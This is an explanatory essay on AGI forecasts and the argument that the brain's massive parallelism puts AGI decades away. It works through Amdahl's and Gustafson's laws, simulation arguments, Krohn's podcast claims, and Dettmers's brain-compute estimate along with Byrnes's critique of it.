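# AGI timelines and the argument that the brain's parallelism puts AGI decades away

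## What AGI forecasts predict, and what it means for a brain to be parallel

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can. Forecasters disagree widely about when anyone will build one. Some expect it within a year or two, others in the second half of the century. One argument for a late date is based on the brain's parallelism, meaning that billions of slow cells work at the same time. If general intelligence needs this kind of processing, and computers cannot supply it soon, then AGI is a long way off.

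### What counts as AGI

The term AGI has never had one meaning. The earliest definition in *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, comes from Mark Gubrud's 1997 writing on nanotechnology and international security. He described systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", which includes physical work as well as desk work. Earlier expectations also included physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later proposal, the "coffee test", requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's home.

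Most recent definitions of AGI exclude physical work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. METR's definition covers the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that someone could in principle check. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

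OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this work includes plumbing and nursing, but a system that does no physical work could still qualify because the definition requires only "most" of it. METR also lists cruder economic tests, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed the most physical of these milestones in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. It is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, that could keep running and making copies of itself if every human died. She thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. There is no agreed test for which of these milestones counts as AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent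 Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point in reply to Nvidia's chief executive, who had just announced that AGI had arrived.

Forecasts of AGI can differ by years depending on how it is defined. Metaculus, a website that pools its members' predictions, runs one question on "weakly general AI" and another on "general AI". In mid-2026 the median date was September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the full version. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the conditions for both. Those for the weak version include scoring well on a school mathematics exam, read from images of the pages, and exploring an old Atari game. Those for the full version include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, and a robot that can assemble a model car.

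Robotics lags behind other abilities, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, so the full version could come later than a system that does most remote jobs. It could also come earlier, because its conditions include nothing about long projects or new scientific ideas. A system might meet them all and still fail at most office work.

Even among purely cognitive definitions of AGI, the forecast date depends on how much the definition requires. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and gives it a 50% chance by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later.

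### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a single year is a poor way to state one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of early dates, publishes his as a probability curve. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, analyzes this curve, which forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median, the year by which he thinks the odds are even, is 2030. The middle 80% of his probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

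Curves like this have a long right tail because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive almost arbitrarily late. The tail puts the median later than the peak. Ord's own curve, for AI that could take over the world and that doubles the pace of science and technology, is broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

Forecasters do not all report the same interval. Metaculus gives the dates at which the probability reaches 25% and 75%, so its range for general AI, March 2028 to October 2036, holds only half of the probability, with a quarter on either side. In early 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) still had 1.7% of its probability after 2199.

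Some medians also carry a condition that headlines lose. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiply the two together and the chance of AGI by 2050 comes to about 40%. The year at which the odds are even, with no condition attached, then falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since medians across a panel do not multiply exactly.)

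"Decades away" is therefore a claim about where most of the probability lies. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, still puts a 24% probability on AGI arriving after January 2037. Ord thinks that AI could transform the world within a few years, but that ten to twenty years is more likely. People can seem to disagree when they are quoting different parts of the same probability distribution.

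Many considerations could move a median forecast for AGI from 2035 to 2045. But to establish that AGI *must* be decades away, an argument from the brain has to show that there is almost no chance of AGI in the next ten years.

### Serial and parallel work

Suppose a kitchen has to make mashed potatoes for a large party. Peeling each of the sixty potatoes takes one minute, boiling them all takes twenty, and mashing them takes five. One cook finishes in 85 minutes. Six cooks peel in parallel, ten potatoes each, and finish in 35. Sixty cooks take 26 minutes, and so do a thousand, because they have to peel the potatoes before boiling them and boil them before mashing them.

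Peeling potatoes is parallel work because many people can do it at the same time. Peeling, boiling and mashing them is a serial chain, in which each step waits for the one before. A job's serial depth is the length of its longest such chain, which extra workers cannot shorten. One person can do any parallel job one step at a time and get the same result, but it takes longer.

Computers differ enormously in how many operations they can do at once. A processor core, the part of an ordinary chip that follows a program's instructions, works through one stream of instructions at a few billion clock cycles a second. Even a single core is partly parallel, because special instructions let it add or multiply a row of numbers in one cycle. A GPU is a chip with thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers designed it for graphics, where the same calculation has to be done for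 millions of pixels, and it now trains and runs most AI models. A data centre links thousands of GPUs. The rounded figures below use Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, as the example. They count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part, at the low precision that AI models tolerate.

| Machine | Operations at once | Ticks per second | FLOP per second, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
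| One processor core | tens | 3 to 5 billion | about 10^11 |
| One GPU (H100) | about 500,000 | under 2 billion | about 10^15 |
| Data centre with 100,000 such GPUs | about 50 billion | under 2 billion | about 10^20 |

The GPU has a slower clock than the core, so its whole advantage comes from doing more operations in parallel. In practice no data centre reaches the last figure, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

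### The brain's figures

The brain makes the same trade-off to a much greater degree. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo compares the brain with a personal computer. A neuron, or nerve cell, fires at most about 1,000 times a second. The fastest synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next, takes about a millisecond. A personal computer of the time did some 10 billion operations a second, so the brain's basic steps are about ten million times slower.

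Yet a professional tennis player can read a 160-mile-per-hour serve, move, and swing the racket within a few hundred milliseconds. At a millisecond or more per step, that allows a chain of a few hundred steps at most, so the brain has to do everything else in parallel. (Luo notes that some events, such as those inside a single neuron's branches, can be quicker.) Circuits in the retina extract the ball's position, direction and speed within two or three synapses, and the motor cortex then sends commands to the legs, trunk and arm in parallel. The path from eye to brain to spinal cord to muscle is serial but short.

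Parallelism also compensates for the imprecision of individual neurons. A single neuron's signal is accurate to about one part in a hundred. When a downstream neuron averages a hundred such signals, the error shrinks by a factor of ten, the square root of a hundred, to about one part in a thousand.

Luo argues that computers work largely in serial steps and brains in parallel. That contrast fits a single processor core well but a GPU much less well, and a good part of the dispute is about how much of the parallelism argument still holds given that difference.

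Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* gives the human brain 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion connections and a power draw of about 20 watts. An H100 GPU can draw 700 watts. The neuron count is fairly well established (Luo's 100 billion is an older round figure), but the synapse count is less certain because estimates of synapses per neuron vary. Luo's average of about 1,000 gives a total of roughly 10^14, or 100 trillion, while 10,000 would give nearly 10^15. Most published estimates fall between these totals.

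Neurons typically fire far below their maximum rate. Estimates of the average rate across the cortex, the brain's outer layer, range from about 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. The rate is low partly because each spike uses energy and the brain runs on only 20 watts. Signals travel along nerve fibres at about 1 to 100 metres per second, while signals in a wire travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

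Later worked examples use 10^14 synapses and one signal per synapse per second, or 10^14 signals per second for the whole brain. The synapse count is at the low end of its range and the rate is towards the high end, so the errors partly cancel. How many FLOP each signal is equivalent to is a separate and much disputed question.

### Why neural networks suit a GPU

An artificial neural network has a greatly simplified version of the brain's layout. According to Quanta Magazine, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 gave each connection a "weight", a number that sets how much an input counts, and learned by adjusting the weights. Modern networks do the same on a larger scale. Each unit multiplies every input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function f, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000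 inputs each has a million weights. If the weights are written as a grid W, with one row for each unit, and the inputs as a column x, the layer's output is f(Wx), which is a matrix multiplication with f applied to each result. That is why Mitchell Ostrow, a computational neuroscientist at MIT, can describe such a network as "basically just linear algebra" with some nonlinear computations added.

None of the million multiplications depends on the result of another, so a machine with enough multipliers could do them all in one step. It could then total 1,000 products in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. The layer thus involves about two million operations but has a serial depth of only about twelve. Each layer depends on the output of the one below, so a hundred such layers would have a depth of about 1,200.

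This is close to ideal work for a GPU, whose units all perform the same operation on different numbers. But the chip can multiply weights faster than it can fetch them from memory, and the rate of fetching is called the memory bandwidth. Engineers ease this problem by sending many inputs through a layer together. With a hundred inputs, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it a hundred times. Networks stayed shallow for decades, with three layers in the 1990s. According to Quanta Magazine, they grew to dozens and then hundreds of layers only in the 2010s, after computer scientists learned to structure their algorithms so that chips could do the calculations simultaneously.

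## The basic argument: an exchange of 2014 on whether serial computers can be intelligent

In January 2014, a participant in an online discussion of AI made the parallelism argument. They wrote that computers carry out one computation at a time, and that spreading the work over several processors helps with repetitive jobs such as linear algebra, but the gains soon run out. The brain, they argued, is highly parallel and so works very differently. They asked whether there was any reason, then, to think that existing methods of writing algorithms could produce intelligence.

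The first person to reply agreed that brains are parallel but thought this unsurprising, because every organism consists of huge numbers of similar cells signalling to one another, and evolution was far less likely to produce a fast sequential computer. On this view, the brain's design is a reason to expect artificial minds to be designed differently, but not a reason to doubt that a fast serial program could be intelligent. The same person granted that nobody yet had the algorithms for general intelligence, but thought a few specific inventions might be enough. They expected a single cluster of processors to roughly match the brain's raw computing power within about a decade.

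The questioner was not persuaded, and replied that if the only intelligence we know of is massively parallel, people should at least hesitate before assuming that a serial machine could be intelligent. The questioner also argued that the brain's parallelism differs from software's, because a parallel program sends the same repetitive task to many processors, whereas clusters of neurons compute semi-independently and still coordinate. The questioner had never thought that raw computing power would be the obstacle.

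Others then joined in. One pointed out that evolution had produced parallel intelligence, but that no attempt to produce serial intelligence had yet failed, since humans had been trying for only a short time, on computers that might still be too slow. Another wrote that any parallel algorithm can run on a serial computer, so parallel hardware only saves time, and that what matters is which algorithms people manage to design.

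### The premises, and three conclusions people draw from them

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The human brain is the only general intelligence we know of, and it is massively parallel.
2. General intelligence therefore needs massive parallelism.
3. Computers work one step at a time.
4. Adding processors soon stops making a computation faster, so computers cannot acquire the parallelism they lack.

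People in the exchange talked past each other partly because these premises can lead to three different conclusions. The table gives each a name.

| Version | Conclusion | Premises behind it | What it still needs to reach "decades" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | No serial machine can be generally intelligent, however fast it is | 1, 2 and 3 | Computers will stay serial for decades |
| Cost | A serial machine could be intelligent, but would be too slow or too expensive | 3 and 4 | How far machines fall short, and how fast they improve |
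| Programming | Nobody knows how to write the program | 1, if the brain's methods are unlike those of known programs | How long the missing discoveries will take |

None of the four premises contains a date, but the cost version can be used to calculate one. If machines fall short by a factor F, and the computing power one can afford doubles every d years, the wait is d × log₂F years. A shortfall of 1,000 takes about ten doublings, or twenty years if each takes two. The programming version has no such formula, because nobody knows how many discoveries are missing or how often they come. The questioner had conceded the point about computing power and was mostly defending the programming version, while several replies argued against the impossibility version.

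### The hundred-step rule

The comparison between brains and computers is nearly as old as the computer. John von Neumann, who designed the layout that most computers still follow, made it in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) recounts that he found the nervous system digital at first sight, because a nerve either sends a pulse or does not. In their introduction to a later edition of von Neumann's book, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put more weight on parallelism. They wrote that a brain built like a serial digital computer would be a "computational tortoise", and that the real brain is faster because it is massively parallel and analog.

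Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, gave the contrast its best-known form. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), they observed that cognitive scientists had based their models of the mind almost exclusively on conventional serial computers, and proposed massively parallel models instead. Their main reason was how little time mental tasks take. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues explained this in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987) with a calculation like the one for the tennis player. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. That is enough time for about a hundred steps of a few milliseconds each, while the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general.

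The same timing limits how much information neurons can send one another. In a few milliseconds a neuron can fire once, twice or not at all, which conveys a few bits at most. That is too little for a complicated description, so the brain must hold most of its knowledge in the pattern of connections between neurons. This is how "connectionist" models got their name.

The number of neurons sets another limit. About a million nerve cells carry signals out of each eye. If each cell stands for one point in the image, a brain with a separate neuron for every possible line between two points would need about 500 billion neurons for that job alone, roughly five times as many as it has. Even so, Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called the small number of sequential steps the most obvious constraint. That constraint is still a standard motivation for connectionist research.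 Thomas and McClelland (2022), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, open by observing that large networks of simple units can solve some complex tasks in a modest number of sequential steps.

The rule covers quick acts such as recognising a face. At the same 200 steps a second, someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for 720,000 sequential steps, so the rule does not show that all thinking takes only a few of them.

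It also drew an objection from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, much as a conventional program does. Chater and Oaksford quote the pair's reply that the hundred-step limit rules out only the "absurd" hypothesis that the brain runs its programs the way an electronic computer does. What counts as one step depends on the machine. A single step in a theory of thinking might take millions of neurons working together, and a symbolic theory could be parallel too.

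More important for AI, the limit comes from the slowness of neurons. Feldman and colleagues estimated that electronic switches are about a million times faster, so a machine built from them could take a hundred million steps in the half-second a brain needs for a hundred. The rule is good evidence that a device made of slow parts has to be parallel to react quickly, but it is too narrow to establish premise 2, which is about devices of any kind.

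### One processor doing the work of many

The Rochester group studied its parallel networks by simulating them on computers. One example in their 1987 report is a network for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people see alternately from one side and from the other. The network has 26 units, which stand for the depth of the corners, the relations between them and the two readings of the whole cube. Through its 138 links, compatible units strengthen each other and rival units suppress each other until one reading dominates.

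All the units in the model act at once, but the group's simulator called a separate function for each unit and each link in turn, roughly 164 calls per round of the network. The result is the same as if everything had happened at once, provided the program keeps the old values until it has computed all the new ones.

This method works for any parallel computation. Suppose P processors finish a job in T steps. Together they perform at most P × T operations. A single processor can perform the first step's P operations one after another, store the results, and do the same for each later step, finishing after about P × T operations. Bookkeeping multiplies this by some modest constant. With q processors, the time is at most about PT/q + T.

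Suppose each of the brain's 10^14 signals per second, the figure from the previous section, counts as one operation. A processor core that does 3 billion operations a second would need 10^14 / (3 × 10^9), or about 33,000 seconds, to work through one second of brain activity, which is a little over nine hours. A day of brain activity would take 91 years. If each signal needed a hundred operations, one second would take 39 days. These figures leave out the time the core would spend waiting for data from memory.

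The argument holds even if the brain has no clock and many of its signals vary continuously. A simulation has to divide time into slices and round the signals off, but seven bits are enough to match the precision of one part in a hundred that Luo, writing in Nautilus, gives for neurons. Thinner slices only make the simulation take longer.

The impossibility version of the argument therefore fails, at least as an argument about parallelism. Defending it would require claiming that the brain does something no computation can approximate. Some people believe this, but it would be an equally strong objection to a computer with a trillion processors.

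The version of the argument about speed holds up much better under the same calculation. In another online thread, *Is parallel processing necessary for AI?*, one participant argued that nobody could tell sequential from parallel processing if both finished in the same time. Others answered that what is possible in principle may not be practical, as when a serial computer needs nine hours to do what the brain does in one second. Closing that 33,000-fold gap would take about fifteen doublings in speed, or thirty years at two years per doubling. It might well take longer, since the clock speed of processor cores has barely risen since the mid-2000s. If computers really had only one core, this reasoning could support the claim that the brain's parallelism puts AGI decades away.

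One processor can always simulate many, but many processors cannot always finish a task sooner than one fast processor. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on earlier ones. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, yet adding machines speeds up only the stack. If parts of intelligence resemble the hard puzzle, computers' fast serial steps give them an advantage over brains.

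### Do extra processors soon stop helping?

Premise 3 was already out of date in 2014. The New York Times opinion piece *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* counts "brains are parallel, but computers are serial" among the weak arguments against comparing brains to computers. Even the first desktop computers had some components that worked in parallel, and by 2014 researchers were also training neural networks on GPUs. The cost version of the argument therefore depends on premise 4, which has a respectable history.

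It goes back to Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) estimated that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs did "housekeeping", the work of managing data, and that this work had to happen in sequence. Programmers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. Even with a separate processor for the housekeeping, then, a computer could not run more than five to seven times faster than a sequential one. Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but others turned the reasoning into a law. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N processors share the rest, then

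speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

The same limit applies to the kitchen in the previous section. Boiling and mashing take 25 of the 85 minutes, so no number of cooks can make the meal more than 3.4 times faster. Similarly, suppose a computing job takes 100 hours on one processor and 5% of it is serial. With a thousand processors, the serial part still takes 5 hours and the rest takes about 6 minutes. The speed-up is just under 20, and even a million processors would not raise it above 20.

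In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories argued that this was the wrong calculation for most real work, because people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem. An engineer simulating a bending beam, for example, will use a finer grid and let the run take as long as before. The parallel part grows with the grid, while the time for loading the program and similar chores stays about the same. Suppose again that a run takes 100 hours, 5 of them serial, but this time on the thousand-processor machine. In the other 95 hours, the processors do 95,000 processor-hours of work. One processor would need 95,005 hours for the whole job, so the speed-up is about 950.

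The two formulas are consistent. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson defined the serial percentage by the running time on the parallel machine, while Amdahl's law uses the time on a single processor. On a single processor, the serial share is five hours out of 95,005, or about 0.005%, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speedup of 950. The two men disagreed about whether the serial share stays constant as problems grow.

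On a machine with 1,024 processors, Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia measured speed-ups of 1,021 for stress in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid. The serial fractions of these programs were between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula with a fixed task gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. The team had shown only that a fixed task was a poor model of what scientists do with large machines, but according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), newspapers ran stories within days suggesting that it had disproved a basic law of computing. In a 2007 note printed alongside a reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel wrote that scaled problems make the serial part negligible.

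Parallel hardware can speed up neural networks greatly under either formula. The hundred-layer network in the previous section does about 200 million operations with a serial depth of about 1,200. Dividing the operations by the depth gives the largest possible speed-up for a single input, roughly 170,000, and this network is small by present standards. Developers also do what Gustafson described by using larger machines to train larger networks on more data.

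The brain is an even better case. At 10^14 signals and 200 steps a second, it averages 500 billion signals per step. Premise 1 therefore undermines premise 4, because if intelligence is the kind of work that the brain's layout suggests, it is close to ideal for a machine with many processors.

Foresight Institute's undated post *HEPP* (human-equivalent processing power) uses this to reverse the argument. If intelligence were strongly serial, Amdahl's law would make the new parallel hardware nearly useless for AI. The brain's parallelism is a good reason to expect the opposite, in which case "the hardware for AI is basically here". The post was too casual about how much hardware that would take, but its logic is sound. Anyone who accepts premise 1 should think that GPUs bring AGI closer.

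The 2014 exchange also included a forecast that one cluster would roughly match the brain within a decade. A thousand H100s, which date from 2022, have a theoretical peak of about 10^18 FLOP per second, or 10,000 FLOP for each of the brain's signals. The forecast therefore came true unless one signal is equivalent to more than 10,000 FLOP.

This does not fully answer the questioner's remark about the *kind* of parallelism. A GPU's units all perform the same operation, whereas neurons differ. In an artificial network, however, the differences between units are in the weights, so identical circuits can imitate very different units. Irregular computations do run more slowly on parallel machines. Amdahl estimated the slowdown at a factor of about three to ten, which is a delay of three to seven years if performance doubles every two years.

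A more serious problem is wiring. Feldman and colleagues noted that a neuron can connect to thousands of others, while on the chips of 1987 one element rarely fed even six others. The version of the argument about computing resources is strongest as a claim about moving data between units, and Amdahl's law does not determine how many resources that takes.

### How much one example can prove

The evolutionary reply is an objection to the step from premise 1 to premise 2. Neurons are so slow that an animal whose brain did everything in sequence would complete only a few hundred operations before a predator reached it. Brains therefore had to evolve to be parallel, whether or not intelligence requires parallelism.

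The questioner replied that the one known example is still some evidence. Both sides can be right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that general intelligence needs massive parallelism. If it does, the first intelligent species is certain to have a parallel brain. If it does not, but slow cells would have forced the same design anyway, a parallel brain is equally certain, and the probability stays at 50%. Now suppose instead that evolution had a one in five chance of finding a mostly serial design, if such a design could work. Then seeing a parallel brain raises the probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. One in five seems generous for an animal made of cells this slow, so the known example is very weak evidence.

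The brain's layout may even make the job look bigger than it is. A child who knows the multiplication table by heart answers "seven times eight" in one step, while a child who can only add needs several steps but much less memory. A brain with slow steps and trillions of connections would rely on memory wherever possible. A computer could use more steps and less memory, so some of those 10^14 synapses might be unnecessary, though nobody knows how many.

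The claim that no one had ever tried and failed to build serial intelligence was less convincing. By 2014, AI researchers had been writing mostly sequential programs for almost sixty years, and those programs had done poorly at vision and everyday language. Slow computers may partly explain this. Neural networks running on parallel chips then did better, which suggests that the questioner was right that parallelism is valuable but wrong that computers lack it.

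Running a mind is also different from producing one. A finished brain works in parallel, but evolution arrived at it through a very long series of generations, each of which had to live before the next could begin. If finding the right design takes a long series of trials, extra processors may speed up each trial, but the trials must still happen one after another. This is a better reason for caution about dates than the brain's parallelism, though researchers can choose their next trial on purpose, which evolution could not.

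### Krohn's version of 2022

The argument reappeared in 2022 on the podcast SuperDataScience, whose host, Jon Krohn, speaks as a neuroscientist. A recent guest, Jeremie Harris, had argued that AGI might be only a few years away. The number of adjustable weights in language models was growing tenfold every couple of years, and some people expected models to reach human-level intelligence once they had as many weights as a brain has connections. Krohn thought a model of that size might be only a decade or so away, but gave three reasons why size alone would not be enough.

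One argument was that the brain has dozens of specialised parts, such as the hippocampus for forming memories, whereas a language model repeats a single design many times. Another was that biological neurons are more complex than artificial ones and are supported by other kinds of cell, which AI systems leave out. The last was about parallelism. Krohn thought that computers were "nowhere near replicating" the number of brain cells that process signals at once, and that doing so would take a vastly different approach, "perhaps one day something like quantum computing", which was not yet in sight on that scale.

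How far computers were from matching the brain's parallelism depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can do more than half as many operations at once as the brain has neurons. The brain has 2,000 times as many synapses as the data centre has units to do these operations, but each unit is nearly two million times faster than the quickest neuron.

The appeal to quantum computing is not relevant. Describing the state of fifty quantum bits takes about 10^15 numbers, but measuring them yields only fifty ordinary bits, so a quantum computer does not work like a vast parallel machine. A quantum program is faster than an ordinary one only if it can make the wrong answers cancel out, which researchers know how to do for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers. To search an unsorted list of a million entries, it needs about a thousand look-ups instead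 of up to a million. The brain's parallelism, as Krohn described it, is the ordinary kind, in which every cell produces a result that other cells can use. More of it requires more ordinary processors, which manufacturers were already selling.

Without the quantum computer, Krohn's parallelism point becomes a claim about how many chips someone can afford and connect. The points about anatomy and cells belong to the programming version and do not depend on parallelism. Krohn said that nobody understands regions like the hippocampus well enough to model them. That would delay AGI only if AGI has to contain something like them, and the episode includes no estimate of how many years it would take to find out.

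## Tim Dettmers's forecasts from hardware limits, 2015 and 2025

Krohn did not estimate how far computers were from the brain, but Tim Dettmers had done so seven years earlier in *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (2015). He estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP per second and thought supercomputers would probably not match it until after 2080. Dettmers wrote the post before starting his PhD and later became known for methods that let large language models run with less memory. In December 2025, he argued in a second post, on different grounds, that AGI will never happen.

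Dettmers's 2015 post makes the cost version of the parallelism argument, in which the wait for AGI is d × log₂F years, where F is the shortfall and d is the doubling time in years. He gave one value for F and three for d, which we can now compare with eleven years of data.

### Each neuron as a small network

Dettmers was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and the firing rate. Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain by about 2020. Dettmers thought Kurzweil's calculation left out most of what a neuron does. He proposed that a single neuron works much like a whole convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and records how well each patch matches. It then often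 keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, which is called max-pooling.

In a neuron, signals arrive at synapses along the dendrites, the cell's branching fibres. Each synapse scales its signal, like a weight in an artificial neural network, and the branches combine the signals across space and over a short time, like a filter. Experiments published in 2013 had shown that a branch can produce its own electrical spike, which amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches. Dettmers compared this to max-pooling. The cell body then adds up the signals that reach it and usually fires, but sometimes fails to. Dettmers compared these failures to dropout, a training method that switches units off at random.

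The estimate multiplies four quantities:

- 86 billion neurons
- 200 firings per second
- 10,000 synapses per neuron, each over 5 time steps
- 250 dendritic branches per neuron (50 dendrites with 5 branches each), also over 5 time steps

Written out, that is

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21.

Dettmers based the five time steps on how long people need to recognise an object reliably, which is about 80 to 200 milliseconds, or 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames a second. He called the total a lower bound because it leaves out gene regulation, the brain's non-neuronal cells, signals that travel backwards through the neuron, and everything involved in learning.

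Some of the estimate's inputs are very high. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses each gives 860 trillion synapses, but the post's own reference figures list about 10 trillion for an adult brain. The rate of 200 firings per second is at least a hundred times the average rate neuroscientists estimate for the cortex. If the whole brain sends 10^14 signals per second, the estimate works out to about 11 million operations per signal.

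Much of the total comes from the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain. It holds most of the brain's neurons, and Dettmers thought it did almost all of the brain's computation. The great majority of its neurons are tiny granule cells, with about 15 inputs and four dendrites each. These feed about 100 million Purkinje cells, which have around 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites each. Using the dimensions he gives for each type, his method yields only about 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second for 50 billion granule cells, but 5 × 10^20 for the Purkinje cells, nearly half of the figure for the whole brain. The Purkinje figure is so high because the method multiplies synapses by branches. A Purkinje cell has ten times as many synapses as the average neuron in the formula and forty times as many branches, so the estimate for each one is 400 times as high.

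Dettmers thought the cerebellum contributes to abstract thinking, but he also wrote that the cerebrum carries out almost all of the brain's important functions. If so, much of the computing power in his estimate goes to the cerebellum, which he considered less important for the abilities AGI needs.

### From 21 doublings to three dates

To measure the computer's side of the comparison, Dettmers preferred HPCG (high-performance conjugate gradient) and rejected LINPACK, the usual benchmark, which is used to rank supercomputers on the TOP500 list. LINPACK solves equations using large, dense grids of numbers. The processors reuse each number many times after fetching it, so they rarely wait for data. In HPCG, each unknown depends on only a few neighbours. The processors do little arithmetic with each number they fetch and must keep exchanging results, so the score depends mainly on how fast the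 machine can move data.

China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world, reached 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP per second on the HPCG benchmark. The brain estimate was 1.85 million times higher, which is 20.8 doublings. Dettmers rounded this to 21 and gave three dates. He got 2037 from what he called Moore's law, 2053 from a doubling every 1.8 years (the rate he gave for the previous sixty years), and 2078 from a doubling every three years.

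The later two dates follow if the count starts in 2015, since 21 × 1.8 is about 38 years and 21 × 3 is 63. The date of 2037 is harder to explain because it requires 21 doublings in 22 years, or one about every twelve and a half months. Moore's law usually means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which would give 2057. Even the popular version, with a doubling every 18 months, gives 2046 or 2047.

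Dettmers favoured the latest date because he thought network bandwidth would limit how fast computers could train neural networks together. Each machine works on its own share of the examples, and then all of them exchange their corrections to the weights. If a network has 100 million weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, and each round of training takes one machine a second, a hundred machines would finish the arithmetic in 10 milliseconds. But sending one full set of corrections over a link of 100 gigabits per second, the fastest becoming available in 2015, takes 32 milliseconds. Adding more machines shortens only the arithmetic, and the extra traffic can make the whole job slower. According to Dettmers, network bandwidth doubled only about every three years.

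He also worried about Tianhe-2's power draw of 24 megawatts, the cost of a chip factory, which was rising by 7% to 10% a year, and the size of transistors, which he expected to shrink to little more than a handful of atoms from around 2025. Because of these limits, and because he thought his estimate of the brain's computing power was too low, he wrote that an estimate beyond 2100 "might not be too far off". In a comment under the post, he said AGI would take at least a century.

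### How much of the estimate is double counting

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, examined the formula term by term and pointed out that it pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch of that neuron. It then pairs each of five recent moments at the synapse with each of five at the branch. Each combination requires at least one operation. But in most pairs, the synapse is not on the branch, or even on the same dendrite. A distant branch responds only to the combined effect of many synapses, so a simulation could process each synapse once and then add up the results branch by branch. That takes 10,000 + 250 steps instead of 10,000 × 250, or about 244 times fewer.

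Byrnes had a similar objection to the time steps. A bank updates an account's balance with each new transaction instead of adding up every past one. A simulated neuron could likewise store its current state and update it, which replaces the 25 combinations of moments with roughly one. Finally, at any given time, most synapses have been silent for the last few hundred milliseconds, and skipping them reduces the computation by perhaps another factor of ten. With all these reductions, Byrnes's rough figure was about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's.

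Byrnes asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate for the brain, because he was only disputing Dettmers's figure of 10^21. Most other published estimates are at least a thousand times lower. In December 2025, Byrnes added a note saying that he no longer endorsed many details of his opening section, which discusses how much computation brain-like algorithms need, but was more confident than ever in his criticism of Dettmers's figure.

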